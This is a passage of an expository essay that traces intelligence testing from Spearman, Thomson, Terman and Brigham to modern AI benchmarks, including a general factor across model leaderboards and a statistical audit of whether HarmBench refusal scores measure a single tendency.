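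The two sides disagree about whom a university or society should honour. That is a value judgement, and the quality of Fisher's mathematics is only one consideration in it. The 1948 letter is a good reason not to name a lecture after him, but it is irrelevant to whether to use the analysis of variance. Statisticians who supported the change could keep using his methods without contradicting themselves.

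### The claim that artificial general intelligence has eugenic roots

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made a similar argument about the origins of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people can. In "The TESCREAL bundle", a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they argued that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements popular among AI developers and their funders. The movements include transhumanism, which seeks to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

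Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was later president of the Eugenics Society. They also see attitudes that the movements share with eugenics, including a habit of ranking people by intelligence. They conclude that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with limited, stated purposes.

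In 2023, James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh attacked an earlier version of this argument for resembling a conspiracy theory and leaving out the socialists and feminists who had also hoped to improve humanity through technology. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2024 that the acronym lumps together people with quite different beliefs. The history of eugenics gives these critics some support. Huxley campaigned for the Eugenics Society in the 1920s, but Aylward and colleagues describe how he and Haldane also helped to publicise the case against the cruder and more snobbish forms of eugenics. Tracing a movement back to Huxley therefore doesn't show which of his ideas it kept.

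The claim is mainly about why people choose to build AGI, and everyone in the older dispute agreed that values influence the choice of goals. Even that choice can largely be explained without eugenics. Being able to sell one general model to many kinds of customers is a sufficient motive for people who have never heard of transhumanism. Whether such a model can be tested adequately is an engineering question, and whether Gebru and Torres are right about it doesn't depend on Huxley's influence.

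The history of a method or definition is useful as a hint about what to examine. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence," a 2023 Microsoft paper about the model GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked intelligence to class and race. The definition mentions reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and one could accept it while rejecting everything in the book. But its origin is a reason to check whether it leaves out abilities that matter.

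### Why a model is not in the position of a schoolchild

All five tests concern the choices of the people doing the measuring, so they can apply to assessments of AI models as well as of children. But unfairly low scores harm different people in the two cases. When teachers at the Jews' Free School graded girls too low, Pearson and Moul used the grades to argue against letting in families like the girls'. An unfairly low score doesn't harm a language model in that way, but its developer may lose customers, and customers may miss a good product.

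The people most at risk are those affected by the model's use, such as patients who get its medical advice or job applicants it screens. For them, a score that is too high is often more dangerous than one that is too low, because it can lead a hospital or an employer to trust a system that makes serious errors. Samuel Dainow's worry about language also applies here, although the test scores the model and not the people who speak other languages. If developers test a model only in English, it may work worse for those people than its published results suggest.

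## Intelligence tests and the single general factor

Pearson asked teachers to sum up each child's intelligence in one grade. An intelligence test instead starts from many separate results, such as how many words a child can define and how many digits the child can repeat, and the tester has to combine them. Adding them up is easy, but it is harder to say what the total measures. The usual answer comes from Charles Spearman, a British army officer who left the service to study psychology.

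### Spearman's general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman tested how well schoolchildren could distinguish nearly identical tones, shades and weights, and compared the results with judgements of how clever they were. At a village school, he had 24 children's results on three sensory tests, and three people's gradings of their intelligence. All nine correlations between a test and a grading were positive, with an average of 0.38.

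Random errors of measurement pull a correlation towards zero, so Spearman corrected for them. The gradings correlated with each other at 0.55 on average, and the sensory tests at 0.25. Dividing 0.38, the average correlation between the gradings and the sensory tests, by √(0.55 × 0.25) gives 1.02, and a second method brought his average to almost exactly 1. He concluded that what the gradings had in common was also what the sensory tests had in common.

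He checked the arithmetic with a rifle target. A man and a woman aimed at the same series of numbered bands, and their hits correlated at 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the corrected figure is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, which is right because they were aiming at the same bands. The correction therefore works for random errors, but not if the people grading the children share a prejudice, because then their errors are correlated.

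Spearman explained the correlations with a single hidden quantity, the general factor or g, which affects every test to some degree. Each test also has a specific part that it shares with no other. A test's loading is its correlation with g. Since any two tests have only g in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. For example, if four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation between the first two is 0.72.

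| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (loading 0.9) | | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Test 2 (loading 0.8) | 0.72 | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 (loading 0.7) | 0.63 | 0.56 | | 0.42 |
| Test 4 (loading 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |

If r12 is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on, then r12 × r34 is 0.72 × 0.42 and r13 × r24 is 0.63 × 0.48. Both equal 0.3024. They must be equal because each is the product of all four loadings. Researchers can't observe loadings, but they can check whether real correlations satisfy this equation and, if they do, calculate the loadings from them. For example, r12 × r13 / r23 is 0.81, the square of the first test's loading. Each squared loading is also the share of the variation in that test's scores that g accounts for, which averages 57.5 percent across the four tests.

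Spearman found roughly this pattern at a preparatory school, among 22 boys who took music lessons. Their ability to distinguish tones correlated at 0.66 with their rank in classics, 0.65 with French, 0.54 with English and 0.45 with mathematics. For musical talent, the correlations were 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.51. If g alone explained these correlations, those for distinguishing tones would be a constant multiple of those for musical talent. The ratios are 1.05, 1.14, 1.06 and 0.88. With only 22 boys, a correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.16, so chance could easily explain the differences between the ratios. But in a sample this small, chance could also have hidden much larger differences.

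Spearman hoped that g would provide a rational basis for public examinations, which could then measure how much general intelligence a post needed and how much each candidate had. He described his finding more carefully, writing that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)".

### Many small causes

The words in brackets matter because a group of functions can produce the same correlations. Godfrey Thomson demonstrated this with dice in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916). He simulated ten tests, scoring each by adding up certain dice from a set of 145. Two tests correlated if they counted some of the same dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with 5 in common, so their correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24.

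No die counted towards more than five of the ten tests, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class. Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 when a general factor is present, came to 1.04. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 pupils even to begin to tell his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

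Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice specially. Thomson later described a model that needs no special arrangement. Suppose that the mind contains 1,000 small, equally important causes, such as pieces of knowledge, habits of thought and effects of genes. Test 1 draws on a random 81 percent of them, test 2 on 64 percent, test 3 on 49 percent and test 4 on 36 percent. Tests 1 and 2 then share about 0.81 × 0.64 × 1,000, or 518 causes, and their correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640), or 0.72. This and the other five correlations match those in the table above, so no analysis of the table can show which model produced it.

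*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson's small causes are just g cut into pieces. In Thomson's later model, any cause can help with any test, so each one is a bit of general ability. Tredoux also points out that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because Thomson had to assume how much of the mind each test uses. Both points are fair, though the first doesn't apply to Thomson's 1916 dice, because none of them could affect more than half the tests.

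The two models still have different implications. If g is one thing, such as the speed of nerve cells, anything that improves it should raise every score, but if it is a total of many things, teaching a child one of them will help only on the tests that use it. Thomson wrote in 1950 that the dispute would disappear if people accepted that a factor need be no more real than an index of the cost of living. Such an index can be useful even though it combines thousands of separate prices.

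Thomson's doubts about g didn't come from opposition to eugenics. In 1946 he gave the Eugenics Society's Galton Lecture, on whether the nation's intelligence was falling. Spearman belonged to the same society.

### Thurstone's rotation

Real tests often depart from Spearman's pattern because some resemble each other more than g would predict. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed 56 tests in 1938 and explained the results by several abilities, including verbal understanding, skill with numbers, memory and the ability to picture shapes.

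Two verbal tests might correlate at 0.65, as might two spatial tests, while each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.33. Explaining these correlations requires two factors, and there is more than one way to choose them.

| | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Each spatial test | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

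The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, added up across the factors. With the first pair of factors, a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.33. With the second pair, the sum is 0.78 × 0.21 + 0.21 × 0.78, which is also 0.33. If the tests are plotted as points on a graph, with their loadings as coordinates, switching from the first pair to the second turns the axes by 45 degrees and leaves the points in place.

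In the first description, a general factor accounts for 49 percent of the differences in scores and a verbal-spatial contrast for 16 percent. In the second, there is no general factor, and two abilities account for 32.5 percent each. Thurstone preferred to turn the axes until as many loadings as possible were close to zero, since he thought it unlikely that every test used every ability. Making the first factor account for as much of the differences as possible is also reasonable, and the correlations don't determine which rule to use. Researchers who extract factors from AI models' benchmark scores face the same choice.

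Thurstone could have reduced the loadings of 0.21 to zero only by letting the verbal and spatial abilities correlate, in this example at 0.51. That correlation also needs an explanation, and g is an obvious candidate. By the 1940s Thurstone accepted that a general factor might exist above the separate abilities.

### The evidence for g

Most psychologists now accept some version of this compromise. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes how John Carroll brought together hundreds of data sets in 1993 and arranged abilities in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow skills at the bottom. Researchers have found a g factor in almost all such data, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that it usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the differences in test scores. According to *The shared variance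 amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI*, the existence of g is now largely undisputed.

The general factor, g, also hardly depends on which broad set of tests researchers use. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues analysed existing scores from 436 adults who had taken three different test batteries, and extracted g from each. The three versions correlated with one another at 0.99 or more. If g were an accident of which questions a test-maker chose, the different batteries should have produced different factors.

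The other strong argument is that g predicts things outside the tests, including school results, job performance, income and length of life. Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2007 on more than 70,000 English children who took ability tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated with a general factor in the examinations at 0.81, which is unusually high for a psychological measurement and an outcome five years later.

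These results refute the idea that g is meaningless, but they don't show that it is a single cause. If g were the total of many causes, it would also recur across large test batteries and predict examination results. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* says Thomson's model is "not easily dismissed", since it seems impossible to devise tests that don't share some mental processes. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, in which abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

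Spearman also went beyond the evidence when he claimed that any test could measure g if it correlated with g highly enough. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance* objects that a test usually predicts a particular kind of performance better if it resembles that performance. The general factor is most useful for predicting broad outcomes.

### What Binet, Goddard and Terman wanted from a test

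Spearman had a theory of intelligence but no practical test. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published one in Paris in 1905, for a more limited purpose. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes it as a way to identify pupils with learning difficulties and separate them from other pupils. Binet wanted these children to have special classes, and he thought good teaching could make them more intelligent. In 1909 he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who believed a child's intelligence could never increase.

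Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for the "feeble-minded" in New Jersey, brought Binet's scale to the United States in 1908 and used it to look for what he considered an inherited defect. In 1913 his assistants tried it on immigrants at Ellis Island, and about four-fifths of the Jews, Hungarians and Italians they tested scored as feeble-minded. But each group had 50 people or fewer, the assistants had passed over anyone who seemed obviously normal, and they used interpreters to test people who had just got off a ship. Goddard admitted that the samples were not representative. By 1928 he had also given up his belief that mild feeble-mindedness was incurable.

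Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, published the most influential American version of Binet's test, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. In *The Measurement of Intelligence*, published the same year, he predicted that tests would bring many thousands of "high-grade defectives under the surveillance and protection of society". He also described two boys with low scores and said that their level of intelligence was very common among Mexican, Native American and black families. He went on to write that their "dullness seems to be racial" and to demand separate classes (quoted in New World Encyclopedia, *Lewis Terman*). Terman had no proper comparison of races to support this and was predicting what future research would find.

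He repeated the belief in 1932, writing that the environment would never fully explain the differences between black and white test scores. According to a memoir on the National Academy of Sciences website (2024), he noted in his own copy in 1951 that he was less sure.

Binet and Terman used many of the same questions for different purposes. A low score could get a child extra teaching, or it could count as evidence that extra teaching was pointless. Justifying the second use requires knowing that the score measures a fixed limit, which a test of what a child can do today can't establish.

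### Making the scale

*The Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Scale*, by Terman, Lyman and colleagues, describes five years of work involving 1,700 normal children. The final scale was based mainly on about 1,000 of them, from schools in average districts. Terman left the foreign-born children out of the results.

Terman moved questions up and down the scale and adjusted the pass marks until the average child's "mental age" matched their actual age. A child's intelligence quotient, or IQ, was mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so these adjustments made the average IQ 100. An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 125.

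To decide which questions were good, he divided the children into high, middle and low groups by IQ. He considered a question satisfactory only if the high group passed it clearly more often than the low group. But the IQs came from the same collection of questions, so this rule favoured questions that agreed with the rest and would have rejected a good test of an unrelated ability. Selecting questions this way tends to make g look stronger. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that psychologists defined, measured and explained intelligence in a circular way. Question selection can't fully account for g, though, because Spearman found positive correlations among school subjects that nobody had selected by this rule.

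David Wechsler's adult test of 1939 used the bell curve more directly. Wechsler replaced mental age with a person's rank among others of the same age, and converted that rank to a score on a normal curve with an average of 100. The standard deviation is now usually 15, so someone who does better than 84 percent of people their age scores 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 percent scores 130.

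Suppose that on a test of 60 questions, half of people get more than 40 right, 16 percent get more than 45, and 2.3 percent get more than 55. Going from 40 to 45 correct answers then adds 15 points of IQ, and so does going from 45 to 55. These gains are equal because of how the scale is defined, not because anyone has discovered that five questions at one level equal ten at another. The scale would produce a bell curve however the raw scores were distributed. This is convenient for comparing people, but the curve is not evidence of how intelligence is distributed, just as Galton's grades were not evidence of how civic worth is distributed.

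### Boys, girls and other groups

Critics of intelligence tests often say that test-makers dropped questions until boys and girls averaged the same, but left in the differences between races and classes. Terman's writings support part of this. In 1916 he did not equalise boys' and girls' average scores. Girls scored 2 or 3 points higher at most ages up to 13, and he thought the difference was real but too small to matter. He used some questions on which boys did better, such as arithmetical reasoning, and others on which girls did better, such as repeating digits.

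For the 1937 revision, however, Terman and Maud Merrill discarded a few trial questions with the largest sex differences. They explained in their manual, *Measuring Intelligence*, that these questions were probably unfair. They didn't try to remove class differences, although the children of professionals averaged about 20 points more than the children of day labourers. Terman had also found a class difference in 1916, and attributed most of it to inheritance. The criticism is therefore right about sex and class in the 1937 revision. It doesn't apply to race, because Terman and Merrill standardised the test on white children only and so had no racial difference to keep or remove.

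Terman and Merrill expected the sexes to be equal and the classes to be unequal, and they treated a difference between the sexes as a flaw and a difference between the classes as a finding. As at the Jews' Free School, ancestry could hardly explain a large difference between boys and girls on one question, which may well come from what people teach them. But the homes of professionals and labourers differ much more than the experiences of brothers and sisters do, so a question that favours professionals' children deserves at least as much suspicion. The test was already widely used, and Time reported that some 250,000 people, many of them schoolchildren, had their IQs scored with the older version in a single year.

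### Brigham and the US Army tests

The largest early collection of scores came from the US Army. During the First World War, a committee that included Terman and Goddard devised tests that the Army gave to about 1.75 million men. Those who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures. Some Alpha questions required knowledge of American life, such as what Crisco was (a cooking fat) and why Christy Mathewson was famous (baseball).

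Carl Brigham, a psychologist at Princeton, analysed the results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923). Immigrants who had lived in the United States longer scored higher, and those who had been there over 20 years did about as well as men born in the country. The obvious explanation is that they had learned English and become familiar with American life. Brigham instead took the scores as a measure of inborn intelligence and concluded that each wave of immigrants had been less intelligent than the last, as fewer of them came from northern Europe. He warned that American intelligence would decline and called for stricter limits on immigration.

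Congress limited immigration in 1924. Historians disagree about how much the army tests influenced that decision, since many members of Congress already wanted the restrictions for other reasons.

In 1930 Brigham retracted his conclusions in an article in *Psychological Review*. He now accepted that one could not fairly compare people who had grown up with different languages. He also argued that the parts of the Alpha test didn't measure the same thing, so it made no sense to add them into a single score, let alone to combine Alpha and Beta in one scale, as he had done. He wrote that his study, "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences", had collapsed.

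Few scientists have withdrawn their own work so plainly. But he could have seen the main problem in 1923, because his own tables showed that scores rose with years of residence. The journalist Walter Lippmann had also objected in 1922 that nobody had shown the army tests measured inborn intelligence.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

Disputes about intelligence are bitter partly because we praise people when we call them intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li treat intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, a point they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence* (2002). "Tall" only describes a person and "good" mostly praises, but when we call someone "open-minded", we describe how they respond to new evidence and also approve of it.

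Because "intelligent" is also praise, people who disagree about which abilities deserve admiration will disagree about what an intelligence test should contain. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) defines intelligence, in the everyday sense, as being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that someone thinks worth solving. Spearman's preparatory school taught Latin, and classics came first in his ranking of subjects. A ranking of the abilities that farmers value would have started from different tests. Genetics and Human Agency's *Does IQ measure cognitive capacity?* notes that calling people unintelligent often means that they couldn't do better, as well as that they are doing badly now.

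Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by defining intelligence as g, which is just a statistical quantity. This works as long as they use g only as a technical term. But they still have to choose the tests, and if they call the result "general intelligence", readers will again take the term as praise. Johnson and colleagues compared three test batteries and found that they agreed, which shows that the choice among tests of the usual kind matters less than one might expect. It doesn't show that those tests cover everything people reasonably mean by intelligence.

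The findings are still not a matter of opinion. Researchers make a value judgement when they decide that examination results are worth predicting, but that judgement doesn't determine whether the correlation with those results is 0.81. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li accept this, and argue that once researchers have settled what to measure and why, they should judge the results by the evidence alone.

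### Four values in modern psychometrics

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes, is now a highly technical field, and most of its researchers don't campaign for social reforms. Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021), in *Values in Psychometrics*, argue that four value judgements remain in its methods. They infer these judgements from published models rather than by asking psychometricians, so their findings describe the methods and not the beliefs of individual researchers.

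Psychometricians tend to prefer models in which people differ by degree. A standard model places everyone on a line from less ability to more. Other models sort people into types or, like Thurstone's, give each person a profile, but leading journals publish fewer of them. Wijsen and colleagues consider the preference partly egalitarian, since slave owners and Nazis claimed that some people were different in kind. That reading seems generous given the history, because Galton and Terman ranked people on a single line and still treated those at the bottom as a threat.

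The second is objectivity, in the sense that a score shouldn't depend on who marks the test or which questions it happens to include. The evidence on teachers' grades at the Jews' Free School shows why people would want objective scores. Using them also moves power from teachers to the people who make tests.

A third is usefulness over truth. Many psychometricians treat a factor as a summary of the data and don't ask whether it corresponds to anything in the mind. This is close to Thomson's view of g, and it is harmless if the user only wants a prediction, but it is not enough to support Terman's claim that a low score reveals an inborn limit.

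Fairness is the clearest case, because psychometricians have several definitions that can't all hold at once. The most common one requires that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, regardless of their group. Another requires that people with the same score do equally well afterwards, for example at college. A third requires that the people selected include a representative share of each group.

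Suppose that group A has an average ability of 100 and group B an average of 90, perhaps because B had worse schools. The test works the same way for both groups, so it is fair by the first definition. In each group, the scores have a standard deviation of 15, and 80 percent of the variance in scores reflects real ability, while the rest is luck. One person from each group scores 110. Because of the luck, the best estimate of each person's ability lies between their score and their group's average. For the person from A it is 100 + 0.8 × 10, or 108, and for the person from B it is 90 + 0.8 × 20, or 106.

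The same score therefore predicts slightly different results at college, and the test fails the second definition. To satisfy it, a college would have to mark people down for belonging to group B. With a pass mark of 110 for everyone, 25 percent of group A and 9 percent of group B would get in, so the test would fail the third definition. A statistician can calculate these figures, but the college has to decide whether it owes applicants equal treatment for equal ability, the most accurate prediction or a fair share of the places.

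## Single scores for the capability and safety of AI models

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values enter AI benchmarks and intelligence tests at the same three points: when testers select the tasks, when they decide what would make the test valid, and when earlier choices make later ones hard to change.

SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, averages scores on eight tasks into one score for general language understanding. Critics cited by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li thought its makers had picked the tasks largely for convenience. HELM, a later benchmark from Stanford University, starts instead from uses that its makers consider important to society and reports several measures for each.

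Testers face a similar choice when they check whether a score is valid. Psychologists check IQ scores against school results, but an AI tester might want a score to predict how well a model does office work or performs in languages other than English. No score can predict everything equally well, so the tester has to decide which outcomes matter most.

Earlier choices can also reinforce themselves, which is known as path dependence. If a school gives low scorers less teaching, they are more likely to score low again. Similarly, AI researchers invest in the kinds of model that do well on current benchmarks, and other kinds fall further behind. Nobody knows, for instance, how good Bayesian models would be if they had received the money and engineering that went into neural networks.

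The parallel is closest in how tasks are selected. Path dependence differs between the two cases because a developer can change a model to suit a test far more easily than a school can change a child.

### How models differ from human test-takers

The statistics that psychologists developed for intelligence tests work best with a large sample of people whose scores don't depend on one another. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that AI models lack this independence. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping internet text, and tune them to do well on known benchmarks.

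There aren't many models, either. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard with 548 entries, but some were the same model at different effort settings, and only 96 entries had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study.

Scores on two tests can be correlated just because newer models do better on both. Suppose one older model scores 30 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in writing, and another scores 40 percent in mathematics and 30 percent in writing. One newer model scores 80 percent in mathematics and 90 percent in writing, and another scores 90 percent in mathematics and 80 percent in writing. Within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at writing, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.92.

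Psychologists would get a similar result if they tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together. IQ tests avoid the problem by comparing children with others of the same age, but AI leaderboards usually make no comparable adjustment.

### Putting 179 models on one scale

AI models released a few years apart can be hard to compare because they may have no useful test in common. Old models fail nearly every question on a hard benchmark, and new ones correctly answer nearly every question on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

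The method borrows from item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each test-taker together. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

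Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula gives scores of 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5. On a harder one, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, they would score 1 percent and 26 percent.

Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer adjusts all of them until the formula's results are as close as possible to the models' actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. A model that took both an old benchmark and a new one helps connect the two. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old commonsense test.

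Like g, the index predicts something outside the tests that went into it. Another group of researchers had estimated how long people take to do the tasks that each model can complete. The index accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of these times, compared with a median of 62 percent for the single benchmarks that had enough data.

But Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't really capture a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that a second number would capture much of this variation. He called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

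How much a model's skill in one subject affects its ranking depends on how many benchmarks on that subject the index includes. Suppose model A scores 80 percent on coding and 50 percent on images, while model B scores 60 and 75 percent. B has the higher simple average, by 67.5 to 65. If someone splits the coding benchmark into two equally difficult halves and counts each as a benchmark, A leads by 70 to 65, although neither model's answers have changed. Ho and colleagues point out that their index has the same weakness, because it uses average scores rather than answers to individual questions. Their collection also probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so those subjects count for more, although nobody decided that they should.

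### Evidence for and against a general factor

A single index would be easier to defend if all the benchmarks measured much the same ability, as Spearman thought school subjects did. Several studies suggest that they nearly do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the differences between 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes a 2024 study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, which found an average correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and a general factor that accounted for 66 percent of the differences. Both percentages are higher than is usual for human intelligence tests.

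These figures are not directly comparable with the human ones, because the models came out at different times. In the 96 complete entries, the first of three factors accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. With so few models, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to about 33 points. Kearns had made a similar adjustment for model size on another leaderboard, which lowered the average correlation there from 0.64 to 0.48.

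So a general factor remains after both adjustments, though it is probably smaller. Adjusting for date may remove too much, since newer models are better and some of that improvement is general. Whether to adjust for date depends on the purpose. A historian measuring AI progress since 2023 should not, but a company choosing between two models released this autumn gains nothing from knowing that both are better than GPT-4.

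Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict a model's benchmark scores. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools. A model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variation in its score on one of these four, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. The improvement appeared consistently with the statistical methods that predicted best, but it disappeared with some others.

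Some other findings count against a single factor. Krakauer found that its share rose to 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64 percent among those released after developers began training models to reason at length, though the second group had only four models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a general factor but also reports connections between tests that the factor does not explain, such as one between a school mathematics test and a general knowledge test that includes science questions.

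A model with a higher total score can still be worse at a specific ability. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better overall than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max but worse at perceiving colours. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rule for when to stop adding them, and Zhu cites studies of language models that found three factors and eight factors.

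Even a large general factor wouldn't show that models have one underlying ability. The factor might come from a mechanism the models share, or from training on much the same text. In the second case, the explanation would resemble Thomson's, in which many small causes produce a general factor.

### The audit of HarmBench

Safety scores often combine behaviours that have less in common. HELM Safety, another Stanford project, tests models on five benchmarks and publishes the average. Four of the five include requests that a safe model should refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues asked whether any of these four benchmarks measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

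On three of the benchmarks, almost every model passed almost every question, and average pass rates were between 92 and 94 percent. These benchmarks were saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the models, so they did not help answer this question. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67 percent, could still separate them.

Saturated tests still affect an average. Suppose two models both score 93 percent on the three saturated tests, but one scores 50 percent on HarmBench and the other 80 percent. Their averages over the four tests are about 82 and 90 percent, so a 30-point difference on HarmBench becomes a 7.5-point difference in the average.

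Stewart and colleagues analysed the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench requests. Of the requests, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 put the harmful request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two AI models had graded every response, and the researchers counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks.

The audit then hid a fifth of the pass/fail results and tried to predict them from the rest. If models differ only in how readily they refuse, one number per model, together with the properties of each request, should predict the hidden results about as well as several numbers per model.

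Stewart and colleagues measured the errors by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability predicted for the actual outcome. Perfect predictions would have a log-loss of zero, and predicting a 67 percent chance of a pass every time would give about 0.63. The last column below shows each log-loss converted back into a typical value of p.

| Method of prediction | Numbers per model | Log-loss | Typical p |
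|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: requests differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate models | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Simpler: requests differ only in difficulty | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Best with one number: also allows every model some minimum chance of passing | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Separate numbers for direct, scenario and copyright requests | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Separate numbers for seven subjects, such as cybercrime | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

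The 0.470 makes the single score look worse than it is. A simpler method that also used one number per model reached 0.330, so most of the gap between 0.470 and 0.258 comes from the basic method's poor predictions rather than from its use of a single number. The fairer comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. That difference is smaller but consistent, since the three-number method did better in all five rounds of hiding and predicting.

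Much of it seems to come from the copyright requests. Models' tendencies to pass direct and scenario requests correlated at 0.79, but their tendency to pass copyright requests correlated at only 0.45 with the first and 0.60 with the second. Stewart and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on having memorised it in training, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

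Without the copyright requests, two numbers still predicted better than one in every round, but the difference was small. The scores were 0.278 for two numbers and 0.293 for one (lower is better), which correspond to typical probabilities of 76 and 75 percent. A single refusal score therefore loses only a little information about the remaining 298 requests.

Including the copyright requests in the total can hide large differences in how models handle dangerous requests. For example, a model that passes 90 percent of the dangerous requests and 20 percent of the copyright requests would get a total of about 72.5 percent. A model that passes 70 percent of the dangerous requests and 80 percent of the copyright requests would get the same total, although it fails three times as many dangerous requests.

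### Developer differences that depend on matching

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic to check whether models from different developers behave alike when their refusal scores match. This applies the first definition of fairness from the college example to models. When they matched models on the total score, 13 of the 398 requests showed a difference between the developers that chance would rarely produce, but only one did when models were matched separately on direct, scenario and copyright requests. A second statistical check found 17 such requests using the total score and two using the separate scores.

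A total that combines different skills can produce such differences. Suppose one developer's models are good at avoiding copyrighted text, another's are good at refusing direct requests, and their totals are equal. Comparing models with equal totals will then make individual copyright requests appear to favour the first developer, although the models actually differ in how they handle copyright generally.

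But matching more finely can also hide real differences. If one developer has trained its models to refuse help with cybercrime, matching them on their cybercrime scores removes most of the effect of that training. Stewart and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out. Two cybercrime requests still showed a difference after matching by subject.

The audit has other limits. It used the 81 models that happened to be on the leaderboard, and models from one developer share training methods, so they provide less evidence than 81 independent test-takers would. It predicted hidden results for models already in the data, which is easier than predicting how a new model will behave. The passes and failures depend on two AI graders and a strict pass mark, and HarmBench's original scoring system might give a different pattern. The audit shows that one dimension is too few, but it doesn't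 establish how many there are, since three and seven did about equally well.

### What 56 benchmarks agree on

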